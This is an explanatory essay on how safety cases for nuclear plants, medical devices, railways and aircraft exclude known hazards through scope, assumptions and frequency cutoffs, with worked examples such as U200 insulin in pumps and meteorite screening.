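# Excluding Known Hazards from Safety Cases: Scope, Boundaries and Assumptions

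## Safety cases, hazards and the boundaries they are argued within

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and some medical devices, and a regulator often examines the case before the system may operate. No safety case covers everything. The authors choose a scope (the systems, uses, conditions, life stages and harms the case claims to cover), draw a system boundary between the system and its surroundings, and rely on some assumptions, which are statements they do not prove. Any of these choices can take a hazard (a condition or event that can lead to harm) out of the argument. If the authors know about the hazard and remove it this way, without making it less likely or less harmful, they have excluded it.

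Official definitions of a safety case limit its scope. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, "to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. Security, environmental protection and transport have separate cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants the maker of a drug pump to show that it has dealt with the hazards of the pump's intended use in its environment of use, a much narrower set than all the pump's hazards.

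### Where safety cases came from

British industry developed safety cases over several decades, mostly in response to accidents. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces them to the nuclear power industry after the 1957 accident at Windscale. Legislation in 1965 made them compulsory in that industry. The early cases were narratives in which engineers described a design and gave their reasons for it. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive (HSE) drafted rules requiring hazardous sites to produce something close to a safety case. Offshore oil stayed under an older permit system until an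 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended goal-based safety cases, which the industry then had to adopt.

According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK then fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade. It is hard to tell from a before-and-after count how much of that fall the safety cases caused. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at the University of York, found little serious research into whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort. They call the evidence base poor, but grant that such studies are very hard to run for any safety method.

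The explicit argument was added to safety cases later. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design in which computers handled more functions, including the safety-critical shutdown system. Engineers realised they had no good way to fit computers into the existing kind of case, so they began to set out how the evidence met the goals. The cases were still hard to follow. Rushby quotes three York researchers who reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases before they could find the argument.

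### Who writes, reviews and approves one

The organisation that creates the risk normally writes the case. In the British nuclear industry that is the "dutyholder", the organisation responsible for the site, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the case as "written and owned by a dutyholder". Independent reviewers check it, and ONR's inspectors assess it when deciding whether to permit an activity. Offshore, under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), a case counts as current only once the competent authority, HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly, has accepted it. Operators need a further acceptance before dismantling a fixed installation, according to Oil and Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. European rail law gives the work to a "proposer",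 such as the railway company making a change, and has an independent assessment body judge it.

The party that wants the system approved also drafts the scope of the safety case. Reviewers can object to the scope, but they start from that party's description of the system.

The arrangement failed badly with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. One of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the original manufacturers had produced the RAF's entire safety case. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had any part in it, and few there knew that it existed. In his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints that outside consultants wrote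 rail safety cases and that auditors followed the paper trail without asking whether the cases were adequate.

### The order of work

The sequence is much the same from one industry to the next. For railways, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) gives it the force of law:

1. **Define the system and its use.** The proposer writes down the system's purpose, functions, boundary, interfaces and environment, along with the "assumptions that determine the limits for the risk assessment".
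2. **Identify hazards.** A competent team looks for all reasonably foreseeable hazards of the system as defined, and enters them in a hazard record.
3. **Estimate the risk.** Risk here combines how often accidents happen with how severe the harm is.
4. **Reduce it.** The team selects safety measures, turns them into requirements and demonstrates that the system meets them.
5. **Argue that the residual risk is acceptable.** Residual risk is whatever remains after the measures. The usual British test is whether the dutyholder has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets cost count against further reductions.

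Teams repeat this process. Medical device makers follow nearly the same order under the international standard ISO 14971, as *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* describes it, and keep monitoring their risk controls afterwards.

In the second step, the team searches for hazards only in the system defined in the first, so a narrow definition gives a short list that no later step will lengthen. The Commission saw this danger, and the regulation makes the proposer responsible for managing the risks of fitting the system into the railway as a whole, however the proposer defines that system.

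### How scope travels through the case for an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient at a controlled rate. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that makers submit a safety case when they seek clearance to sell a pump. Suppose a company builds a pump to give insulin to adults on hospital wards.

The safety case first defines the system. FDA draws the boundary widely, to include the tubing, the accessories, any connected network, the patient, the surroundings and the user. But the manufacturer writes the indications for use, which state the environment, the route into the body, any specific uses and the patients to be treated. Here, the environment is wards and the patients are adults.

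FDA then asks makers to evaluate all hazards in the context of the intended users and conditions of use. Its examples include children, pets and vermin that damage the pump, a patient at home who tampers with the settings, and a lay user who cannot work out how to start it. The maker of a pump intended only for wards has much less reason to analyse these. The company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the hazards of lay operation if it had included home use, and to consider altitude and exposure to water if it had included transport.

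The risk estimate inherits the same limits, since the company will judge how often a programming error occurs by thinking about trained nurses. So do the safety measures, which might include an alarm loud enough for a ward, and the tests, which the company runs on the configurations it means to sell. At the end it can argue that the pump is acceptably safe for adults on wards. A hospital that sends the pump home with a patient has the same hardware and no argument for it. (Scope does not excuse everything. FDA also tells makers to consider "predictable misuse".)

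Insulin strength is a real example of a hazard that a safety case can exclude. A millilitre of concentrated U200 insulin contains twice as much insulin as a millilitre of ordinary U100. According to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*, mixing up the two in an automated pump could change the dose by a factor of two, which could cause dangerously low or high blood sugar. The package insert for U200 states that it should not be used in insulin pumps, so a pump maker can write its safety case for U100 alone. The doubled dose is then outside the case, although it is a known hazard and still physically possible.

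Where people draw the boundary can affect how they judge even an event that has already happened. *Setting a Safety Boundary* describes an incident in which a hospital's automated drug dispenser stopped responding after a software upgrade, just as an emergency patient needed medication. Staff worked out what had gone wrong, sent runners for the drugs and saved the patient. The clinicians were judging the machine and called the system unsafe because the patient had nearly died, while the managers counted the staff as part of the system and praised it because the patient had lived.

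### Writing the argument down

Many authors now draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, maintains the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* describes how smaller claims support a larger one, and a *solution* points to an item of evidence. The other three elements are drawn beside the argument. *Context* gives the information a reader needs to interpret a claim, an *assumption* is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and a *justification* gives the reason for a choice.

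The standard's example of a strategy is to argue by eliminating all hazards, with the attached assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified". This is a large assumption to leave unsubstantiated, but the notation at least makes it visible to reviewers.

An invented fragment for the insulin pump needs five elements:

- **Goal:** The pump delivers insulin within 5 per cent of the programmed dose.
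- **Context:** Adult patients on hospital wards.
- **Assumption:** The reservoir contains U100 insulin.
- **Justification:** Clinicians accept a 5 per cent error for this treatment.
- **Solution:** Flow accuracy test report.

A solid-headed arrow runs from the goal to the solution and means "supported by". Hollow-headed arrows run from the goal to the other three elements and mean "in the context of". If the reservoir is filled with U200, the pump still moves the right volume of fluid and the test report is still accurate, but the patient receives double the dose. No step of the argument has failed, because its author asserted the goal only for cases in which the assumption holds. Context works in a similar way. According to the standard, contexts "define or constrain the scope over which the claim is made".

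Under SCSC's rules, a context or assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, so the author need not repeat it. This keeps diagrams readable, but it also means that one small oval near the top can exclude a hazard from forty pages of analysis on which the exclusion never appears. Rushby complained in 2015 that the exact meaning of context elements was still in dispute, so two teams could read the same box differently. Haddon-Cave, who had seen GSN drawings yards long, warned of the "false comfort in complexity".

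### Unidentified, reduced and excluded hazards

Somebody who reads only the conclusion, that the pump is acceptably safe, cannot tell what became of any particular hazard.

A hazard may be missing from a safety case because nobody identified it. It then appears in neither the hazard record nor the argument, and the only remedy is to search better or to learn from accidents. When FDA reviewed problem reports on infusion pumps, it found some in which the manufacturer could not determine the problem and had reported it as "unknown". Later analyses traced many of these problems to correctable design faults, some of which were probably hazards that no one had listed.

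When a hazard has been reduced, the safety case records both the hazard and the measure that reduces it. For example, if an infusion pump's line is damaged, or the pump is much higher than the patient, gravity can pull the drug through unchecked. The manufacturer reduces this risk by fitting a mechanism to prevent free flow, and tests it. A reviewer who doubts that the mechanism works can ask for the test results.

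The U200 hazard is also on the record, or ought to be, but the pump maker has put no measures in place against it. The safety case leaves the hazard out because it covers only U100. Leaving it out does not change the risk to a patient who gets U200 by mistake. Test results cannot show whether the exclusion is justified, so the reviewer has to ask whether the reason for it is good and whether anyone else is dealing with the hazard.

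The line between reducing a hazard and excluding it can be unclear. A warning label is a safety measure if the maker shows that nurses read it and act on it, but it works as an exclusion if the maker prints it and then reasons as though the event could not occur. The three categories also do not cover every failure. By Haddon-Cave's account, the fatal fire risk on the Nimrod was among the 40 per cent of risks that the safety case had not closed off or properly mitigated. Those responsible signed the case with the risk still open, and nothing in that account suggests that anyone had argued that the risk was out of scope.

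### Why every safety case leaves something out

A safety case cannot achieve complete coverage, because engineers would have to explore what Rushby describes as all the circumstances a system will encounter and everything that could go wrong. Both are potentially infinite, and engineers have finite resources, so they have to stop somewhere.

Trying to cover everything also does harm. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, so readers lost sight of the hazards that mattered. He also agreed with the York academics John McDermid and Tim Kelly that no system is absolutely safe and that systems normally enter service with limitations. An unconditional claim of safety would be false, so ONR expects each case to define its scope, including its boundaries and any limits to its validity, such as time periods and assumptions.

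Authors of safety cases and risk assessments exclude known hazards by these main routes:

1. a frequency cutoff, which drops events rarer than a stated rate;
2. a limit on operating conditions, such as the roads and weather an automated car is designed for;
3. reliance on operators or users to respond correctly;
4. a statement of intended purpose, which leaves other uses out;
5. the transfer of a hazard to a supplier, a deployer or someone who later modifies the system;
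6. the omission of deliberate attack;
7. a boundary around the technology that leaves out the people and organisations surrounding it;
8. the choice of which dangers a frontier AI developer's safety framework covers;
9. limits on the AI models, life stages and comparisons that a risk assessment takes in.

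## How an exclusion changes what a safety claim says

A manufacturer that leaves U200 insulin out of its safety case has shown only that its pump is safe if the reservoir holds U100. Every exclusion turns "the system is safe" into "the system is safe if A holds", where A is whatever must be true for the excluded hazard not to occur.

The conditional claim may be true, and useful to anyone who can make sure that A holds. People usually go wrong later, when they use the conclusion without the condition, and this can happen without anyone lying. For example, a hospital that sends a ward pump home with a patient may have read only that the pump is acceptably safe.

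Some official definitions include the condition. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A condition that is easier to miss appears in EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006), written for European air traffic control. Under the manual, the safety case for a change normally considers only the risks that the change creates or modifies. It relies on an assumption, or on evidence from a separate safety case, that the situation before the change was at least tolerably safe. A team could therefore write a sound case for a new procedure in airspace that was already dangerous.

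In a GSN diagram, an assumption attached to a minor, low-level claim also limits the top claim, even if the top box doesn't mention it. Rushby's complaint about context elements still applies, since *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes their effect on claims as largely informal. The safety case's author therefore has to work out by hand which conditions apply to the top claim.

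### What the missing condition does to the number

If a safety case gives a probability of harm, the law of total probability shows what the exclusion has left out:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

If a safety case assumes that a condition A holds, it supports a claim only about P(harm | A), the chance of harm given that A holds. People who use the system are exposed to P(harm), the chance of harm whether or not A holds.

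Suppose a system causes harm at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours, while A holds. When A fails the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and A fails in 1 per cent of hours. Then:

P(harm) = (10⁻⁷ × 0.99) + (10⁻⁴ × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is eleven times the figure in the safety case, and about nine-tenths of the harm happens in the 1 per cent of hours that the case does not cover. Making the system ten times safer while A holds would cut the total harm by only about 8 per cent, whereas halving the time for which A fails would cut it nearly in half. The true rate would stay within twice the stated rate only if A failed for no more than about one hour in a thousand.

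The exclusion does no damage to the figure if A almost never fails, or if the system is nearly as safe without it. But to know that, the authors need rough values for P(not A) and P(harm | not A), and having left the hazard out, they may have estimated neither. (Several exclusions can also be negligible one at a time and matter when added together.)

The "1 per cent" can mean two things. Nurses might load the wrong insulin in one hour out of every hundred, so harm builds up steadily in every hospital and someone can count the errors. Or there might be a one in a hundred chance that the assumption is false everywhere, say because the manufacturer was wrong to think that a new cartridge keeps U200 out. The average risk is the same, but in the second case either all pumps have the low rate of harm or all have the high one. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability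 of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) call the first aleatory uncertainty, which concerns how the world behaves, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which concerns whether our beliefs about it are right. They think software engineers have neglected the epistemic kind.

### When the doubtful condition is the argument itself

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to doubt about the whole argument, letting A stand for "the argument is sound". A report might put the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but that figure is conditional on its reasoning containing no serious flaw. If there is a one in a thousand chance of such a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe given the flaw, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported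 figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite research on a large database of biomedical papers, of which journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions are a crude guide to errors in a safety argument, since some are for misconduct and many wrong papers are never retracted, but they make a flaw rate of one in a billion seem unachievable.

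The flaw may lie in the underlying theory, in the model built from it or in the calculation. One of the paper's examples of a bad model closely resembles an exclusion. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model omitted the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

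The paper's main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance it would produce a dangerous form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The calculation took around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere, more than a million times the estimate. The safety argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this five years after the collider opened.

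The RHIC case supports the claim that expert arguments contain hidden flaws, but it also exposes the paper's weak point. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, which is lower than before, so a flaw in a safety argument is not in itself evidence of danger. The total risk depends on P(catastrophe | the argument is flawed), which nobody has a good way to estimate. In the one-in-a-billion example, changing that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total to two in a billion, only double the report's figure.

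Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument is the hardest quantity to estimate, so for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) they work out how low it would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the chance of a flaw in its safety report is 1 in 10,000, then the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. Their approach puts the burden of proof on the experimenters, which is defensible when everyone alive is at stake but doesn't follow from the formula.

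The argument also has a limited range, as the paper says. If the calculated risk is already 10 per cent, allowing for a flaw might change it to only 10.001 per cent. The adjustment is normally tiny in absolute terms too, so it matters when a billion lives are at risk but not for a house fire. Critics worry that the argument would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this kind of worry by its usual name, "Pascal's mugging". The paper replies that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply answers the pencil example but is less help where someone has proposed a speculative mechanism, and those are the cases people argue about.

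The warning about very small numbers holds up. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Nobody can be that sure of a long chain of reasoning. Such a figure means that the disaster is impossible if the argument is right, and a reader still has to ask how likely the argument is to be right. Independent arguments for the same conclusion help far more than an even smaller figure from one argument, because all of them would have to fail before the conclusion lost its support.

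The same problem arises in safety cases for ordinary machinery, at probabilities far above 10⁻⁴⁰. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that a new aircraft fails catastrophically at most once in a billion flights, and certain that it does so at most once in a thousand. The assessor can guarantee only that the risk on the next flight is at most about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the one-in-a-billion figure. If the assessor can't limit how high the failure rate might be when the claim is wrong, the guaranteed bound on risk can't be lower than the probability that the claim is wrong. By the 2011 paper's formula, using a claim of 10⁻⁴ to support a failure probability of 10⁻³ then requires 99.91 per cent confidence in the claim.

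Use without failure quickly lowers the worst-case probability of failure. In one of the 2011 examples, an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the worst-case probability is about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,700. But this reduction is valid only if the demands represent real use. Fifty successful days with U100 in the reservoir give no information about a day with U200, so the evidence accumulates only for use without the excluded hazard.

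One advantage of an exclusion over a hidden flaw is that the authors know which condition the claim depends on, so someone can find out how often it fails.

### Fallacies in three real safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports a search for faulty reasoning in safety cases. The researchers found eight publicly available cases, in fields from commuter rail to nuclear engineering, and chose three that a reader could follow without specialist knowledge. Two of the researchers independently read each case and marked any reasoning they thought faulty, then compared notes and agreed on a list.

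| Safety case | Material reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across the whole of European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The totals count a fallacy once if both reviewers marked it. The waste store's total also excludes one item that they later decided was sound reasoning.

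Most of the 29 had little to do with exclusions. That case repeatedly cited irrelevant evidence, such as the fact that a training programme had been specified as proof that the programme was valid. The other two cases are more relevant. For the waste store, a panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse, and the safety case described how the panel worked without giving any of the scenarios it had rejected. Greenwell and colleagues recommended naming some of the rejected scenarios, with the reasons. The waste store case also assumed that future people who disturb the site will have present-day technology or moderate improvements on it, although the case covers the next ten million years. The reviewers conceded that it was hard to see how to avoid this assumption.

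The clearest example is in the airspace study, where one of the two arguments concluded that the airspace was safe because each region was safe. Neither argument covered handovers between controllers in neighbouring regions. Both reviewers marked this as fallacious composition, which means inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are, while ignoring how the parts interact. Handovers happen at the borders between regions, so dividing the work by region excluded this hazard, although nobody had decided to exclude it.

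The researchers compiled a taxonomy of 33 fallacies from this reading and five existing lists. An exclusion can produce several of them besides composition. Leaving out rejected scenarios is omission of key evidence. Using "safe" to mean "safe on wards" in the body of a safety case and plain "safe" in the summary is equivocation. Dropping the condition altogether falls under what the taxonomy calls anecdotal arguments, which show that a claim holds in some circumstances but not that it holds in general. The GSN standard's sample assumption is that the analysts have identified all credible hazards. Greenwell and colleagues give almost the same sentence as an example of arguing from ignorance, which it is unless the author can cite a thorough search.

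The researchers concluded that fallacies are "prevalent" in safety arguments, but three documents are too few to support that. They chose the three for readability, two were preliminary studies, and the reviewers expected to find fallacies. The counts are also uncertain. In the first case, 15 of the 29 fallacies came from one repeated inference, and the two reviewers marked only four of the same items. The researchers also did not assess whether any of the systems was unsafe. The study does show that such errors get into serious published safety cases, and that two careful readers of the same nine pages can find mostly different ones, which is a good reason to have more than one reviewer look for missing conditions.

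### In defence of conditional claims

Authors cannot avoid making conditional claims, because no argument can cover everything. Chen (2025), in the NASA memorandum *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, gives a philosophical reason to accept this. On her account, someone knows that a car is safe if they have ruled out the relevant ways it might not be, and which ways are relevant depends on who is speaking. A buyer who has studied the crash tests can truthfully say he knows the car is safe, while an engineer who designed part of its safety system, and has rarer failures in mind, can truthfully say he doesn't know that. Chen compares "safe" to "flat", since a highway is flat by the standard of highways even though a laboratory mirror is flatter. If "safe" meant that someone had ruled out every possibility, nobody could use the word.

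Another, more practical defence is that a modest claim is easier to support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), on cases for the most capable AI models, describes a trade-off between the strength of a claim and the confidence one can have in it. The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s is an example. According to the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, the software that shuts the reactor down was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence was good enough. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported it.

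I would not call that an exclusion, but the same reasoning applies. The reviewers weakened the claim, then checked that the rest of the plant did not depend on the stronger version. An author who only adds a condition has skipped that check. An author can always find a condition that makes a claim true, such as the pump being switched off, so the fact that every claim needs conditions does not justify any particular condition.

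Chen's theory does not justify dropping the condition either. Something that is "safe" by the speaker's standard may not be safe by a listener's different standard. She warns that regulations can give consumers false confidence when they are less strict than consumers assume.

### A test for a justified exclusion

Five questions separate an exclusion that a reader can rely on from one that only shortens the argument.

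1. Is the hazard named? "For use on hospital wards" leaves readers to work out for themselves what the authors have left out. "We have not analysed U200 insulin, which would double the dose" does not.
2. Is there a reason? It should bear on how often the condition fails and how bad the result would be, or point to another safety case that covers the hazard. "Out of scope" only repeats that the authors excluded it.
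3. Is the condition enforced or monitored? ASEMS tells projects that go ahead with caveats to ask how the people who need to know will hear of them, how anyone will enforce them, and whether the caveats create new hazards.
4. Has someone able to manage the hazard accepted it? ASEMS wants people with direct knowledge of the subject to agree any assumption that evidence cannot replace, and to do so before the report is up for review. For land systems, the person responsible for operating the equipment signs the safety case too. A signature from somebody with no power over the hazard does not count.
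5. Does the headline claim carry the condition? *Safety Case*, a short guide to what such a document should contain, suggests ending with a statement that the aim has been met "subject to the stated caveats". This is better than nothing, though a reader still has to go and find the caveats.

For the insulin pump, the first two are easy. The manufacturer can name U200 and cite the package insert as its reason. The exclusion is likely to fail the third, because a tired nurse can ignore a printed warning and the manufacturer doesn't know how often that happens. A reservoir that physically accepts only U100 cartridges would pass, and so might a hospital pharmacy that never sends U200 to those wards and checks that none gets there. The pharmacist who controls the stock, not the patient, is also the right person to accept the hazard. The headline claim would then be that the pump is acceptably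 safe for adults on hospital wards, using U100 insulin.

A "no" to any question gives reviewers a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt the claim, and gives the author something to fix, but it does not prove that the system is dangerous. Some questions are more serious than others. The author can add a missing phrase to the headline in a minute. But if nobody enforces or monitors the condition, P(not A) could be almost anything, and rewording the claim will not reduce it.

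## Dropping rare events below a frequency cutoff

Nuclear engineers leave many accidents out of their risk models because the events that would start them are so rare. In effect, they argue that P(not A), the chance that the safety claim's condition fails, is too small to affect the total risk. They do this openly and use published cutoffs, so outsiders can check these exclusions more easily than most others.

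Early reactor regulators had no frequency cutoff. Edward Teller, who chaired the first American reactor safety committee from 1947 to 1949, recalled that it asked each planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design against it. If the committee could think of a worse plausible accident, the planner had to try again. By 1959 Clifford Beck, of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, was complaining that nobody could define a "credible accident" objectively. Both accounts are in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). A frequency cutoff provides a definition of sorts, under which an accident is credible if it happens more often than a stated rate.

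### How screening works

A probabilistic safety assessment models the ways a plant could have an accident and gives a frequency for each. Its main result is usually the core damage frequency, the number of times per year that analysts expect severe damage to the reactor's fuel. In its 2024 guide to these assessments, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cites objectives of 10⁻⁴ per year (once in 10,000 years) for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ per year for new ones.

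Analysts narrow down the list of events in four steps:

1. **List everything.** They write down initiating events, such as pipe breaks and operator errors, and hazards such as fires, earthquakes and aircraft crashes. EPRI's *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, from the power industry's research institute, starts from a catalogue of about 68 external hazards, to which each plant adds any that are peculiar to its site.
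2. **Apply qualitative criteria.** They drop a hazard if it cannot occur at the site (a tsunami far inland), if it develops so slowly that staff will certainly have time to respond, if it cannot damage equipment needed for a safe shutdown, or if the design already covers something worse.
3. **Apply a numerical criterion.** They make a deliberately pessimistic estimate for each remaining hazard. For a fire, they assume that everything in the room fails and that nobody puts the fire out. If even this estimate is below the cutoff, they drop the hazard.
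4. **Model the survivors.** Only these get a detailed analysis of what fails, in what order and with what result.

The estimate in the third step is a multiplication:

core damage frequency = frequency of the hazard × probability of core damage if it occurs

The NRC guide to acceptable risk assessments, last revised in 2020, lets analysts drop a hazard if a conservative analysis puts its core damage frequency below 10⁻⁶ per year. They can also drop it if the hazard the plant was designed for occurs less than once in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ per year) and would damage the core less than one time in ten, which also puts core damage below 10⁻⁶ per year. Another route is to meet the criteria in the NRC's review plan. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues at Westinghouse, which sells reactors, report in *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) that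 the joint standard of the American mechanical and nuclear engineering societies (ASME and ANS) has the same two figures. They explain the 10⁻⁶ as about 1 per cent of 10⁻⁴, the highest total core damage frequency at which the NRC still accepts certain risk-based applications.

The IAEA tells analysts to relate the frequency cutoff to the purpose of the assessment and to the plant's overall core damage frequency, but it gives no number. A review for the OECD found a wide variety of criteria in use.

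The American cutoff is also lower for safer plants. Westinghouse's AP1000 has a core damage frequency of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year from internal events, so a hazard with a frequency just under 10⁻⁶ per year could cause core damage more than twice as often as all internal events combined. The NRC therefore wants a lower cutoff for such designs. For a plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year from internal events, Fiely and colleagues put the cutoff at 10⁻⁸ per year.

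### How small risks add up, and how large ones disappear

Suppose a team drops 200 separate events, each of which would damage the core just under once in ten million years. No single decision looks wrong, but together they come to:

200 × 10⁻⁷ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year

This is twice the objective for an entire new plant, and the model leaves all of it out. Real lists are shorter, but the usual cutoff is higher. If all 68 hazards in EPRI's catalogue were just under 10⁻⁶, they would add up to about two-thirds of the objective for an existing plant. In practice, many are far below the cutoff or impossible at a given site.

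A single hazard can also drop out of the assessment if an analyst splits it into scenarios and compares each one with the cutoff separately. For example, a flood might damage the core at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, five times a cutoff of 10⁻⁷. If the analyst divides it into ten scenarios by water depth, each with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁸, all ten fall below the cutoff and the flood is excluded, although the risk from it has not changed.

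Analysts often have good reasons to split a hazard. Shallow and deep floods, for example, do different damage. Fiely and colleagues split meteorites into 17 size bands and estimate how often one from each band would land close enough to wreck a plant. Sixteen of the bands fall below the cutoff of 10⁻⁸ per year, but together they add up to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. All 17 add up to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ (the paper's printed total is slightly lower than the sum of its rows). Screening band by band would have kept only meteorites between 25 and 50 metres across. Fiely and colleagues correctly compare the total with the cutoff and find that meteorites can't be screened out.

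For fires, the IAEA suggests one limit on the combined risk of all the rooms that analysts drop and another, at least ten times lower, on the risk of any single room. With limits of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, the team with 200 events could drop only about ten of them.

The combined limit would not have caught the flood, because the flood's ten slices total only 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a grouping rule is needed as well. The IAEA allows analysts to screen a hazard in slices but tells them to check that the slicing has not removed the whole hazard or badly understated its risk. The NRC's 2026 guidance has analysts group initiating events that need a similar plant response, and lets them represent each group by its worst consequences. When they later sort whole accident sequences into licensing categories, they must not eliminate any.

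A simpler precaution is to keep the risk estimates for screened-out events in the plant's total. Both the IAEA and the NRC want this for fires that analysts have screened out on numerical grounds, even though nobody models those fires in detail. If analysts treated the flood the same way, its 5 × 10⁻⁷ would still count toward the total. The NRC does not ask for this when analysts drop a fire area on qualitative grounds, since they may then have no figure to add.

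Cliff-edge checks cover hazards that do almost nothing until they pass a physical limit. Water just below the top of a flood wall is harmless, but slightly higher water may reach the emergency generators. A small error in the predicted height can therefore turn a negligible risk into a large one. EPRI recommends a lower cutoff for these hazards but doesn't say how much lower.

### Where the frequencies come from

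All of these checks rely on estimates of how often things happen, and for very rare events the records are far too short. Fiely and colleagues want the frequency of solar flares larger than any so far observed. Sunspot records suggest that there have been none in 400 years. For an event with so few cases, they use a standard statistical estimate:

(number of events + 0.5) / years of observation = 0.5 / 400 = 1.25 × 10⁻³ per year

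By the same formula, reaching 10⁻⁷ from observation alone would take five million years without an event. Fiely and colleagues estimate the solar flare risk at about 10⁻⁹ by multiplying by the chance that the reactor then suffers core damage, which they put at one in a million or less. The low figure therefore comes mostly from confidence in the reactor's design, and a mistake in the model of that design could outweigh it. Partly for this reason, the NRC asks for "demonstrably conservative" estimates, and it says in its 2026 guidance that the grounds for dropping an event must allow for uncertainties in design and operation. In separate guidance, the NRC treats screening as a source of uncertainty about whether an assessment is complete.

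Treating related hazards as independent can greatly underestimate how often they occur together. Suppose an earthquake cuts off a plant's outside power once in 1,000 years, and a flood drowns its backup generators once in 1,000 years. If the two are independent, both happen in the same year about once in a million years. But if one in ten of those earthquakes causes a tsunami that floods the generators, both happen about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often. In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami it caused flooded backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA tells analysts to identify combinations from the full list of hazards before screening any out, because two hazards that each look negligible can be serious together.

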